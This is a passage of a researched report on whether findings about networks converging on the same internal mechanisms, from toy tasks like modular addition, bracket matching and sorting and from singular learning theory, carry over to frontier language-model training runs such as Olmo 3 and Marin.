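# Does small-model evidence on whether neural networks converge to the same mechanisms apply to frontier training runs?

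## What convergence and control mean, and how frontier training differs from the experiments

Neural networks, including the language models behind today's AI assistants, get their abilities from training. A developer picks an architecture and a body of data, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights (its parameters) until its outputs fit the data. Nobody writes the procedure the network learns to follow, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work it out by examining the insides of trained networks. Much of the field's firmest evidence comes from networks small enough to train many times.

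Suppose a developer wants a language model to add numbers by carrying digits, which works for any sum, rather than by recalling sums from the training data. The developer removes repeated sums from the data, trains a few hundred small models, examines their internal workings, and finds the carrying method in nearly all of them. Next, the developer will train a single model with a thousand times as many parameters on a thousand times as much text, most of it unrelated to arithmetic. That model will then go through several further rounds of training that the small models never had. Does the result from the small models give the developer any reason to expect carrying in the large one?

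### Mechanisms, circuits and the induction head

A mechanism is the internal procedure a trained network uses to produce a behaviour, described abstractly enough that different networks could share it. A circuit is the set of parts that carries out a mechanism in one network. For example, two networks that add numbers by carrying digits share a mechanism, but they have different circuits if they use different neurons to do the carrying.

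The best-studied example in language models is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found in models of many sizes. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of these models are transformers, whose characteristic component is the attention head. At each position in the text, an attention head assigns a weight to every earlier position and copies information from each in proportion to its weight. If the text has contained token A followed by token B, and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next.

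The rule takes two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the next position, so the position holding B also records that A came before it. When A appears again, the second head, which is the induction head proper, gives most of its weight to positions that record a preceding A. It therefore attends to B and raises B's probability as the next token. This works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

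Olsson and colleagues compared the same models before and after induction heads had formed, using the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. In that paragraph, "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" and the third time by "Potter". After the induction heads formed, the models were better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter", because they now predicted another "Dursley". Learning more English in general would not explain why they got worse at "Potter".

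Researchers find induction heads with a prefix-matching score. They feed the model a string of random tokens twice in a row, so that knowledge of language doesn't help. If the string has n tokens, the token at position n + i also appeared at position i, and the token that followed it is at position i + 1. In its simplest form, the score is the head's attention weight from position n + i back to position i + 1, averaged over the second copy. A head's weights at each position sum to 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1. With n = 50, a head that spread its weight evenly would score a little over 0.01, and a clean induction head scores close to 1. Olsson and colleagues also require copying, which means the head's output must make the token it attends to more likely.

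### Why convergence and control are not opposites

Convergence means that training runs that differ in network size, data, or seed end with the same mechanism. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of its data. Control means using the training data or its schedule to choose which mechanism a network ends up with. Evidence for either one is not evidence against the other.

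P(m | D, N) is the share of seeds for which a network of N parameters, trained on data D, ends up with mechanism m. Convergence across seeds means that, for a given D and N, this share is close to 1 for some m. Control means that the developer has two usable datasets, D₁ and D₂, for which the share is close to 1 for two different mechanisms. Control in this strict sense therefore requires convergence across seeds on each dataset. If the same data leads to carrying in half the runs and recall in the other half, choosing that data doesn't determine which mechanism a single frontier run will learn, though raising the odds of one mechanism from 50% to 80% would still be useful. Convergence across data, meaning that different datasets lead to the same mechanism, does rule out control, but only over the range of data that someone has tried.

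A seed sweep repeats the same training with different seeds. Even perfect agreement between the runs is no evidence against control, because they all used the same data. When two datasets are compared with one run on each, the difference might be due to chance. A developer who has established control at ten million parameters still does not know whether D₁ leads to the same mechanism at a hundred billion.

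How much networks converge also depends on how finely we describe their mechanisms. All language models share a mechanism if we describe it as "uses earlier text to predict later text", but probably no two do if we describe it neuron by neuron. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single moment in its training. It cites a comparison across training checkpoints and model sizes that found consistency in high-level mechanisms. For a developer, the right level of description is probably the coarsest one that still separates mechanisms that would behave differently on some input that matters. Adding by carrying and adding by recall count as different mechanisms at this level, because they behave differently on any sum that was missing from the training data.

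### What a change of data can change

A data intervention is a deliberate change to the training data (removing, repeating, reweighting or adding examples) that keeps the rest of the run fixed. It can affect a mechanism in four ways, only one of which is control as defined here.

A change to training may alter when a mechanism appears. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and an architectural change that made them easier to form also made them appear earlier. A change to the data might have the same effect. But 5 billion tokens is less than 0.1% of a 5.5-trillion-token run, so a developer who cares about the finished model gains little from getting the same heads sooner, unless something that forms later depends on the order.

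It may also change how strong the mechanism is, such as how many heads carry it or how high they score. Or it may change which mechanism is present at the end of training, which is the effect control requires. If a small run stops soon after a mechanism appears, this effect is hard to distinguish from a change in timing, because the rival mechanism might have appeared later.

Finally, it may change whether behaviour depends on the mechanism. A circuit is load-bearing if removing it damages the behaviour credited to it. Removing the circuit tests this directly, whereas a high prefix-matching score does not establish it, because the score is measured on random tokens rather than ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 tests, each switching off a single attention head, to measure the effect on in-context learning, which is a model's use of patterns in its prompt with no change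 to its weights. They measured in-context learning as the drop in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token. In small models built only from attention layers, almost all of it came from induction heads. They had no such tests for their full-scale models, where the evidence is mainly correlational. Their evidence that behaviour depends on induction heads, the best-understood mechanism in the field, is therefore strongest in the smallest models.

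### How developers train large models now

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has published perhaps the fullest record of a modern training run. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the institute has released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for every stage. In the first stage, pretraining, the 32-billion-parameter model learned to predict the next token over 5.5 trillion tokens. The mixture was 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs and 7% code, and nearly all the rest was mathematical web pages and scientific papers.

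The next stage, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens of a very different mixture. Web pages fell to just over a quarter, while mathematics and code rose to about a fifth each. Synthetic questions and answers made up 14%, written-out reasoning 8%, and instructions with responses 6%. The model then trained on a further 100 billion tokens, a third of them from long documents, to learn to handle longer inputs.

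Post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, had three parts. Supervised fine-tuning used about 2.25 million prompts with model answers. Preference tuning used 200,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer. Reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts, with an automatic checker or a second model scoring each attempt. This stage took substantial computation despite its small number of prompts. The team continued reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 processors to produce an improved version, Olmo 3.1. That took more than a tenth of the processor time used for pretraining, based on the durations Ettinger and colleagues report.

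Other open developers follow the same outline with different numbers. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) documents a model of only 3 billion parameters trained on 11.2 trillion tokens. The percentages of web text, code and mathematics were 85/12/3 for the first 8 trillion tokens, then 75/15/10, and finally 63/24/13. The model was then trained on 100 billion tokens for long inputs and 140 billion tokens of reasoning data, followed by supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, with no reinforcement learning. The reasoning stage weakened the long-input performance that the earlier stage had trained, and Hugging Face repaired it by averaging the weights with those of an earlier checkpoint.

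Marin, an open project that documents its mistakes along with its results, is even further from a controlled experiment. Marin trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 12.75 trillion tokens, starting with 92.6% web text, 6.1% code and 1.3% mathematics. The run went through five phases, none of which the team had planned. Marin then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 6.4 trillion tokens. Training became unstable after 2.7 trillion tokens, so the team changed the architecture by adding a normalisation step inside the attention heads and continued from the same weights. The loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text, recovered within about 10 billion tokens. The recovery in loss doesn't show whether the heads returned to the mechanisms they had before. Outsiders could investigate this using the log of every dataset, setting and code version described in Google Open Source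 Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

These records also contain the closest things to convergence and control experiments at this size, though the resemblance is loose. Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining twice on the 32-billion-parameter model with different seeds, then merged the two results because the merged model scored better. This amounts to a two-seed sweep over about 2% of the training, with both runs starting from the same checkpoint. Marin ran the last trillion tokens of its 32-billion-parameter model twice from one checkpoint. The second attempt used cleaner mathematics data, a better shuffling method and, later on, extra Python code. Its score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 29 to 43. Because the second attempt combined three changes, we can't tell which of them raised the score, and a test score would not identify the mechanism anyway.

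Developers already use small experiments to choose training data, which should count as some evidence that small-model results transfer. The Olmo 3 team chose its pretraining mixture by training many proxy runs (small runs used to predict the result of a larger one), each with 30 million parameters, 3 billion tokens and a different mixture. They fitted a model that predicts task performance from the mixture, then picked the mixture with the best prediction. The final network was about a thousand times larger than the proxies. Marin likewise used a suite of small models to forecast the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model before training it, according to the page for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. But these methods predict how well a model will perform, and two models can perform equally well on the tests while using different mechanisms. Biderman and colleagues describe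 forecasting loss as routine, and forecasting capabilities, biases and safety-relevant behaviour as unsolved.

Olmo 3, SmolLM3 and Marin are stand-ins for frontier runs. A frontier run is the training of one of the most capable models of its time, from pretraining through post-training. Its developer typically publishes neither the data mixture nor the schedule of stages, and often not the number of parameters or tokens. Even developers who release weights tend to withhold the data. The Marin project notes that the pretraining mixtures of Qwen and Gemma, two widely used model families from Alibaba and Google, are unknown. Some developers disclose a summary, as Hugging Face did by filling in the European Union AI Office's template for SmolLM3, which it trained only on public datasets. But a summary of sources isn't enough to imitate a run, which requires knowing what the model saw and in what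 order. Order matters because, as Biderman and colleagues observe, data from late in training influences behaviour more than data from early on.

The experiments are much smaller and simpler than frontier training. In a typical toy study, a network of one or two layers learns a single artificial task, such as adding numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. Small language-model studies use real text, but not much of it. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) reviewed one line of such work, on the effect of a short warm-up on artificial sequences before ordinary training. The earlier studies used at most 1 billion parameters and mostly under 2 billion tokens, so their results might have reflected a head start that longer training would erase. Yamaguchi and colleagues used up to 7 billion parameters and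 100 billion tokens, but could run only two of their configurations with more than one seed.

| | Typical toy study | Typical small language-model study | Frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Thousands to a few million | Up to about 1 billion, occasionally 7 billion | Usually undisclosed; 3 to 32 billion in the open stand-ins |
| Training data | One artificial task, with examples generated at will | Often under 2 billion tokens, recently up to 100 billion, mostly web text | Often tens of trillions of tokens; 6 to 13 trillion in the open stand-ins |
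| Number of runs | Dozens to hundreds of seeds | Often one per configuration, sometimes three or more | One, sometimes with short branches |
| Stages | One | One, or a warm-up and then one | Pretraining, midtraining, long-input training, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, reinforcement learning |

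## Toy tasks that more than one algorithm can solve

Toy networks are very different from frontier models, but some are so small, and their tasks so simple, that researchers can work out the whole algorithm a network has learned. They can then compare the algorithms from two training runs directly, whereas studies of larger models often have only scores to compare. Researchers have done this most often with modular addition.

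### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. If the modulus is 12, then 8 + 6 = 2, just as six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on this task and then worked out how it computed its answers. According to *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), the network was trained on only 30% of the possible pairs of numbers but eventually answered the other 70% perfectly.

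The algorithm, which later researchers named the Clock, turns each number into an angle. For a modulus p, it represents the number a by the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number, the frequency. It then adds the two angles with a pair of school identities:

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

For 8 + 6 with a modulus of 12 and k = 1, each step is 30°, so the angles are 240° and 180°. Their cosines are −0.5 and −1, and their sines are −0.87 and 0. The first identity gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the second gives (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. The angle with that cosine and sine is 60°, which is two o'clock.

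The network scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)). The right answer scores 1, but the neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, score 0.87, and the margin is even smaller with a larger modulus. Networks therefore use several frequencies and add up the scores. If we add k = 5 to the example, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 1.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether networks reliably learn this algorithm. They kept the task fixed, with a modulus of 59, and varied the network's width and its "attention rate", which ranges from 0, where every position gets the same fixed weight, to 1, where the network has ordinary learned attention. Networks with a low attention rate tended to learn a different algorithm, the Pizza.

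The Pizza also places numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 8 and 6 lies at an angle of 210°, and the midpoint between 0 and 2 lies at 30°. These angles are opposite, so both midpoints are on one line through the centre, as is the midpoint of every other pair that sums to 2. The network only has to detect which line the midpoint is on. This takes absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily, whereas the Clock needs multiplication, which attention can supply.

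The Pizza algorithm struggles when its two inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish these pairs even though their sums differ. The score for the right answer therefore shrinks as the inputs approach opposite sides, which doesn't happen with the Clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the two algorithms apart. In one fixed-attention network, a single circle gave the right answer for only 33% of pairs, but three circles that struggle with different pairs reached 91% together.

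The boundary between the two algorithms was fairly sharp, and it shifted with width, so that wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the Clock. At an intermediate rate, a narrow network could learn the Clock and a wide one the Pizza from identical data. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task had arranged their numbers in clean circles, and with two to four layers the figure was between 6% and 12%. Zhong and colleagues left for later work the question of what the other successful networks, which were the majority, were doing.

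### A dispute about shuffles

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set of things where any two combine to give another in the set, and each has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards also form a group. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. In the card example, the network replaces each shuffle with a matrix, chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. This assignment of matrices is called a representation. To score a candidate answer c for the combination of shuffles a and b, the network takes the matrix for "do a and b, then undo c" and adds up its diagonal entries. The sum is largest when the cards end up where they started, which happens when c is right. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the algorithm reduces to the Clock.

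In the main network studied by Chughtai and colleagues, two representations explained 85% of the variation in the outputs, and deleting the remainder did not harm performance. Networks trained from other seeds also used representations, but which ones, how many and in what order varied between runs. In this report's terms, the networks converged on the same mechanism but used different circuits. Chughtai and colleagues called this evidence for "weak universality", in which networks share principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily.

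Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) then trained the same architecture on the same task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, but reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on five cards and 100 on six, and found no sign of matrix multiplication apart from a trivial case that records only whether a shuffle is odd or even. Nearly all the neurons tracked simpler facts, such as whether card 1 ends up in fifth place. Shuffles that share such a fact form a coset, and 25 of these facts are enough to identify any shuffle of five cards.

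A neuron can check one of these facts by adding two numbers that cancel when the fact is true. The first number is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where the first shuffle sends card 1. The second is the negative of the number for whichever position the second shuffle moves to fifth place. The total is zero exactly when the two positions match, which is when card 1 ends up fifth. A standard neuron outputs its total if it is positive and zero otherwise, so a mismatch with a negative total gives the same output as a match. The network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect those mismatches.

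This account predicts that replacing each neuron's output with the absolute value of its total will improve the trained network. The replacement reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to about 4 × 10⁻¹³ without retraining, an improvement the matrix account gives no reason to expect. Stander and colleagues also showed why the earlier evidence for the matrix account had looked so good. The number of cosets that two shuffles share correlates with the diagonal sums in the matrix account, so the outputs fit both accounts.

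I think most readers would agree that the coset reading has better evidence, but the disagreement matters more for the question of convergence. Two capable teams had complete access to tiny networks on a task that mathematicians understand thoroughly, and they reached different conclusions about the mechanism. A claim that two much larger networks share a mechanism needs at least as much testing as one about these tiny networks.

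### What a shared abstract algorithm saves

By this point, it seemed doubtful that networks converge even on arithmetic. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) replied that the known solutions to modular addition are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact Chinese remainder theorem lets us find 8 + 6 modulo 12 from two easier sums. The total leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and by 4, and the only number from 0 to 11 that does the same is 2. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to use in this way. According to McCracken and colleagues, networks approximate the method instead. Each neuron is active for a band of candidate answers close together on the circle for its frequency, and a handful of frequencies together narrow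 the candidates to one. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found this pattern in networks of one to four layers, with and without attention, and for both prime and composite moduli.

In a follow-up, several of the same researchers re-examined the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong's team had published (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). For each frequency, the first layer of neurons after attention arranged the inputs in almost the same shape in both networks, the flat disc that the Pizza algorithm predicts. The researchers conclude that the Clock, as first described, does not arise in practice. One architecture, which received its two inputs side by side without adding or averaging them, formed a doughnut-shaped surface instead. The researchers count this as the same family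 because the disc is a flattened projection of the doughnut.

Modular multiplication gives another reason to be cautious about claiming divergence. Earlier studies had found that networks trained on it use all frequencies at once, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, found four clear frequencies after relabelling each number by its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to produce it. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so the network can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1, the correct answer. The network had turned multiplication into addition and then used the same trigonometric method as networks trained on addition. With a modulus of 113, about 80% of seeds did this, so agreement was still incomplete.

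In their 2025 reply, McCracken and colleagues show that networks converge at an abstract level across architectures and seeds. They accept that the low-level circuits can be very different, much as two programmers can write the same search procedure with different data structures. The choice of frequencies also remains arbitrary.

How much convergence matters to a developer depends on whether the different mechanisms would ever behave differently. In modular addition they would not, because a successful network gets every input pair right whichever algorithm it uses. With a modulus of 59, there are only 3,481 possible pairs. The reply therefore establishes convergence on a task where a developer has little reason to care about the mechanism.

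### Two rules for brackets

Which algorithm a network learns matters more when the candidates agree on the training data but disagree elsewhere. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on such a task, labeling strings of brackets true or false. One possible rule, Equal-Count, accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. A stricter rule, Nested, also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones when the string is read from the left.

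Both rules can be checked by hand with a running total that goes up by 1 for each opening bracket and down by 1 for each closing one. For (()) the total runs 1, 2, 1, 0. It ends at zero, so Equal-Count accepts the string, and it never drops below zero, so Nested accepts it too. For ))(( the total runs −1, −2, −1, 0. Equal-Count still accepts the string, but Nested rejects it because the total drops below zero at the first bracket.

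Every training string satisfied both the Nested and Equal-Count rules or neither, so a network could get a perfect training score by following either one. Li's team then tested the networks out of distribution, on 1,000 strings of a kind absent from training, such as ))((. A pure Nested network rejects all of these strings, and a pure Equal-Count network accepts them all.

All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On the test strings, 66 networks behaved as pure Equal-Count, and 28 rejected at least 90%, which is close to Nested. The networks cluster around rules, as Li and colleagues report, but many fell somewhere between them. Another 18 classified the test strings by the first bracket alone, accepting any that began with an opening bracket. That rule would have failed on the training strings, so these networks must have been doing something else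 there.

Some of the variation came from the network's design. One-layer networks never learned Nested, two-layer networks tended to learn it, and three-layer networks varied most. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favoured Nested in two-layer networks and Equal-Count in the others. Chance also mattered. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, sometimes moved the test score by more than 90 percentage points.

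In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) measure the role of chance more cleanly. They trained 100 networks on the unmodified task, one for each combination of ten sets of starting weights and ten data orders. Most learned Equal-Count but some learned Nested, and on average the networks rejected 31% of the test strings. The networks did not converge, since neither rule was learned by nearly all of them.

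Looking inside the networks helped to predict which rule they followed, but the results also cast doubt on removal tests. Li's team found attention heads that track where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. Among two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% rejected most of the test strings. When the researchers made every head weight all positions equally, networks with one type of tracking head followed Nested less closely, while networks with another type followed it more closely. The second type was therefore a good sign that a network followed Nested, even though the network didn't need it to do so. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, so a removal test on familiar data would have found almost no effect.

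The same ambiguity can arise in language. Li and colleagues also studied 79 transformers that turned English statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network could learn to move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or to move the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules fit the training sentences, but they give different results for a sentence like "The dogs that do wait can bark", which the first rule turns into "Do the dogs that wait can bark?" Here too, some networks followed the first rule and others followed the second.

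### Two ways to sort a list

The bracket researchers deliberately removed the examples that would have distinguished between algorithms. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, October 2026) found that networks learned different algorithms even when no examples were removed. The networks were two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer, trained to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers, although one layer is enough for this task. Every network saw the same data in the same order, and only the starting weights differed.

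The networks sorted lists of 16 items perfectly. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, accuracy either stayed at 100% or fell to about zero in almost every network. The networks that stayed accurate, called "single-stage", didn't use that layer, while the "two-stage" networks depended on it. Two-stage networks also sorted much longer lists almost perfectly, but single-stage networks failed on them.

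The gaps between numbers are the likely explanation. If a list holds K different numbers between 1 and N, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is (N + 1)/(K + 1). With N = 256, that is about 15 for a list of 16, about 4 for a list of 64, and exactly 1 for a list of all 256. In a single-stage network, attention spreads over several numbers just above the current one, and later parts of the network have to pick the right one, which gets harder as the gaps shrink. In two-stage networks, the first layer handles most of the small gaps and the second handles the large ones. Gatmiry and colleagues also found evidence that the first layer narrows the range the second searches.

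A single-stage network can also fail on lists of the training length if they are scrambled runs of consecutive numbers. Random sampling could produce such a list during training, but so rarely that the weakness has practically no effect on the network's training loss.

The solution that uses less of the network can generalise better. When the same team trained the architecture to find the smallest number in a list, single-stage networks coped better with long lists than two-stage networks, reversing the earlier pattern. Two-stage networks struggled when many values lay close to the minimum, which is common in long lists. How well a solution extended to new inputs depended on which rare inputs it handled badly and whether those inputs later became common.

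Gatmiry's team could also choose the outcome by changing the scale of the starting weights. When both layers started at a scale of 0.01, 26% of networks became two-stage. Raising the second layer's scale to 0.013 increased that to 100%, and raising the first layer's to 0.012 reduced it to 0%. A small change in starting scale can therefore determine the outcome when the data do not, though this isn't control in the sense used here, because the data stayed the same.

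Network size had just as strong an effect. On the same task, every network that learned it used the two-stage mechanism when the internal vectors had 32 dimensions, and none did at 80. A seed sweep at either width would therefore have shown perfect convergence, but the mechanism would have differed between the two widths. This is probably the most direct evidence in the toy-model literature against extrapolating from agreement at one size.

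However, with two attention heads per layer, every network sorted long lists well, including those that left the second layer unused. Single-stage networks therefore performed badly only in the design with one head per layer, which no frontier model uses. Extra capacity made the difference between mechanisms harmless in this experiment, while in another it changed which mechanism formed.

### What the data leave open

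In all these experiments, agreement was least assured where the training data did not distinguish the solutions. If two algorithms give the same outputs on the training inputs, the errors there can't favour either, and the choice falls to the starting weights, the architecture and penalties such as weight decay. (There are theoretical reasons why these may favour simpler solutions.)

Large models might agree more than toy networks do, because the huge and varied data used in frontier training should contain examples that separate many pairs of rules. Enough correctly labeled strings like ))((, for instance, would make Equal-Count perform poorly in training. But such examples can be too rare to matter, as they were for the sorting networks, whose training could in principle have included them. Developers also worry most about how a model will behave in situations its training never covered,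 where the data do least to determine its behavior.

A toy network can use all of its weights for a single task. In a large language model, a procedure for matching brackets or adding numbers has to share weights with everything else the model has learned. That competition might favour one mechanism that serves many purposes, or a crude shortcut that uses few weights. Toy tasks can't show which to expect in a model with billions of parameters and thousands of things to learn, although the effect of width on sorting suggests that capacity matters.

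The researchers also knew the possible algorithms in advance. Li's team, for example, could write down both bracket rules before training and build a test to tell them apart. No one has a comparable list of the mechanisms that might lead an AI assistant to give honest answers, so no one can be sure they have built the right test. The rates don't transfer either. The finding that 26% of sorting networks became two-stage applies to one list length, one range of numbers, one width and one scale of starting weights.

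## Theoretical reasons to expect convergence or divergence

The toy networks differed most when two solutions fit their training data equally well. Frontier runs use far more data, and several theories bear on whether such ties persist. The most precise is singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many weight settings produce the same outputs.

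### Loss against simplicity

In singular learning theory, a solution is simple if it leaves its weights a lot of room. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turned this idea into a number that researchers can estimate for a trained network. Start from the network's weights and collect all the nearby settings whose loss is higher by less than a small tolerance ε. As ε shrinks, the volume V of this region usually shrinks as

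V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

Suppose a network has only two weights, x and y, and its loss is lowest at x = y = 0. If the loss is x² + y², the region where the loss is below ε is a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is x²y⁴, it is zero whenever either weight is zero, and λ = 1/4. Dividing ε by 16 divides the disc's area by 16 but divides the area of the region for x²y⁴ by only 2. The solution with λ = 1/4 needs less precise weights, so it counts as simpler even though both networks have two weights.

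The theory concerns Bayesian learning, which gives every weight setting a probability in light of the data (the posterior) instead of picking one setting. A setting with average loss L on n examples gets a probability proportional to e^(−nL), times whatever probability it had before the data arrived. Settings whose loss is within about 1/n of a solution's are nearly as probable as the solution itself, and their volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ. The total probability around a solution is therefore roughly proportional to e^(−nL)·n^(−λ). Dividing the total for solution A by the total for solution B and taking the natural logarithm gives

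log odds of A over B = n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n

plus smaller terms. When the result is positive, the posterior favours A.

Suppose A is simpler than B by 10 units of λ, but its loss is worse by 0.0001 nats per example (nats are the unit of loss under natural logarithms). This means B gives the right answers probabilities about 0.01% higher. With 1 million examples, simplicity contributes 10 × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 138 in A's favour and loss contributes 100 in B's, so the formula favours A. With 10 million examples, simplicity contributes 161 and loss contributes 1,000, so it favours B. The two terms are equal at about 1.4 million examples. If training followed this formula, a seed sweep at 1 million examples would show strong convergence on A, which would wrongly suggest that a run ten times as long would also learn A rather than B.

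In a run of 10 trillion tokens, counting each token as an example, 10 units of λ amount to 299 nats. If B saved one nat on only one token in a billion, its total advantage would be 10,000 nats. Inputs too rare to affect a toy network, like the lists that exposed the weaker sorting algorithm, could therefore determine the outcome of a long enough run.

When two solutions have exactly the same loss, the loss term is zero, and more data of the same kind only increases the simpler solution's lead, from 138 to 161 to 299 in this example. The two bracket rules tie in this way because both fit every training string. A developer who wanted the more complex rule would have to add examples that the two rules treat differently or change the rules' λ.

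Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues observed a switch of this kind in transformers with 2.65 million parameters (*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, 2025). Each training sequence listed inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule, with some noise, and the network had to predict the next output. Each rule came from a fixed set of M rules. The network could estimate the rule from the sequence alone, which works for any rule, or it could memorise the M rules and work out which one was in use, which is more accurate in training but fails on new rules.

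When M was between 16 and 128, the networks first approached the general method and later switched to memorised rules. The estimated λ of the memorising solution rose with M and overtook that of the general method around where this pattern first appeared, as the theory predicts. Anyone who stopped training early would have concluded that these networks had learned the general method.

With 362 rules or more, however, the networks kept using the general method. According to the formula, they should always switch to the more accurate solution eventually. Carroll and colleagues could not tell whether the networks lacked capacity, needed more training or had lost the ability to change, or whether gradient descent differs from Bayesian learning in this case.

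### Whether gradient descent follows the formula

Developers train networks with variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of examples. Applying the formula to SGD assumes that SGD reaches each solution with roughly its posterior probability, and that training time can be substituted for n. Wang and Murfet, whose method for choosing training data relies on this assumption, call it an unproved hypothesis.

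There is some good evidence that SGD behaves roughly like a Bayesian sampler. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compared how often SGD found particular input-output functions with their probability under the Bayesian posterior, and found a strong correlation across several standard networks and datasets. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) modelled late training as diffusion through a porous material. In this model, SGD settles into a modified posterior that leaves out solutions it can't easily reach. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows mathematically that gradient descent with added random noise drifts towards more degenerate solutions, which singular learning theory counts as simpler.

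But real training does not meet the conditions for an exact match. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would sample from a posterior if the noise from its small batches were equally strong in every direction and at every point in weight space. Batches of real data don't produce such even noise. Training also tends to run at the "edge of stability", where the steps are almost too large for the curvature of the loss, and *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) describes this as far from the smooth descent that simpler theories assume. In an image classifier that Lau and colleagues trained, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to a lower λ, but the formula includes none of these optimiser settings.

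A more direct test is to draw weights at random and keep only the networks that classify every training example correctly, which gives true samples from a posterior. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) used this method, but it is so slow that the experiments were limited to 32 training examples, and the sampled networks generalised worse than those trained with SGD. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reached 600 examples by using a sampling technique from statistical physics on networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. SGD's advantage generally shrank as the data grew, which is encouraging for applying the theory to long runs, although 600 images is still a tiny dataset.

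Model size may also matter. Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that, for a simplified model, random guessing generalises worse as width grows and better as depth grows. Frontier models are both wider and deeper than toy networks, so the proof doesn't settle whether the gap between SGD and the posterior grows or shrinks with scale.

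These comparisons measure how well networks generalise on average, but a developer needs to know which mechanism they learn. The bracket task is a harder test. With a million examples, a difference of a third of a unit in λ would give odds of about 99 to 1, so under the posterior, nearly all networks should choose the same rule from almost any tied pair. The bracket networks were far from unanimous. The two rules might have almost identical λ, or the smaller terms in the formula might cancel the difference, but the simplest explanation is probably that SGD follows the posterior only loosely. If so, the formula can help predict which solution training favours, but not what share of seeds will reach it.

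### Wider networks and consistent features

Singular learning theory compares two solutions within one network. Researchers who work on wide networks study how widening the layers affects the outcome of training.

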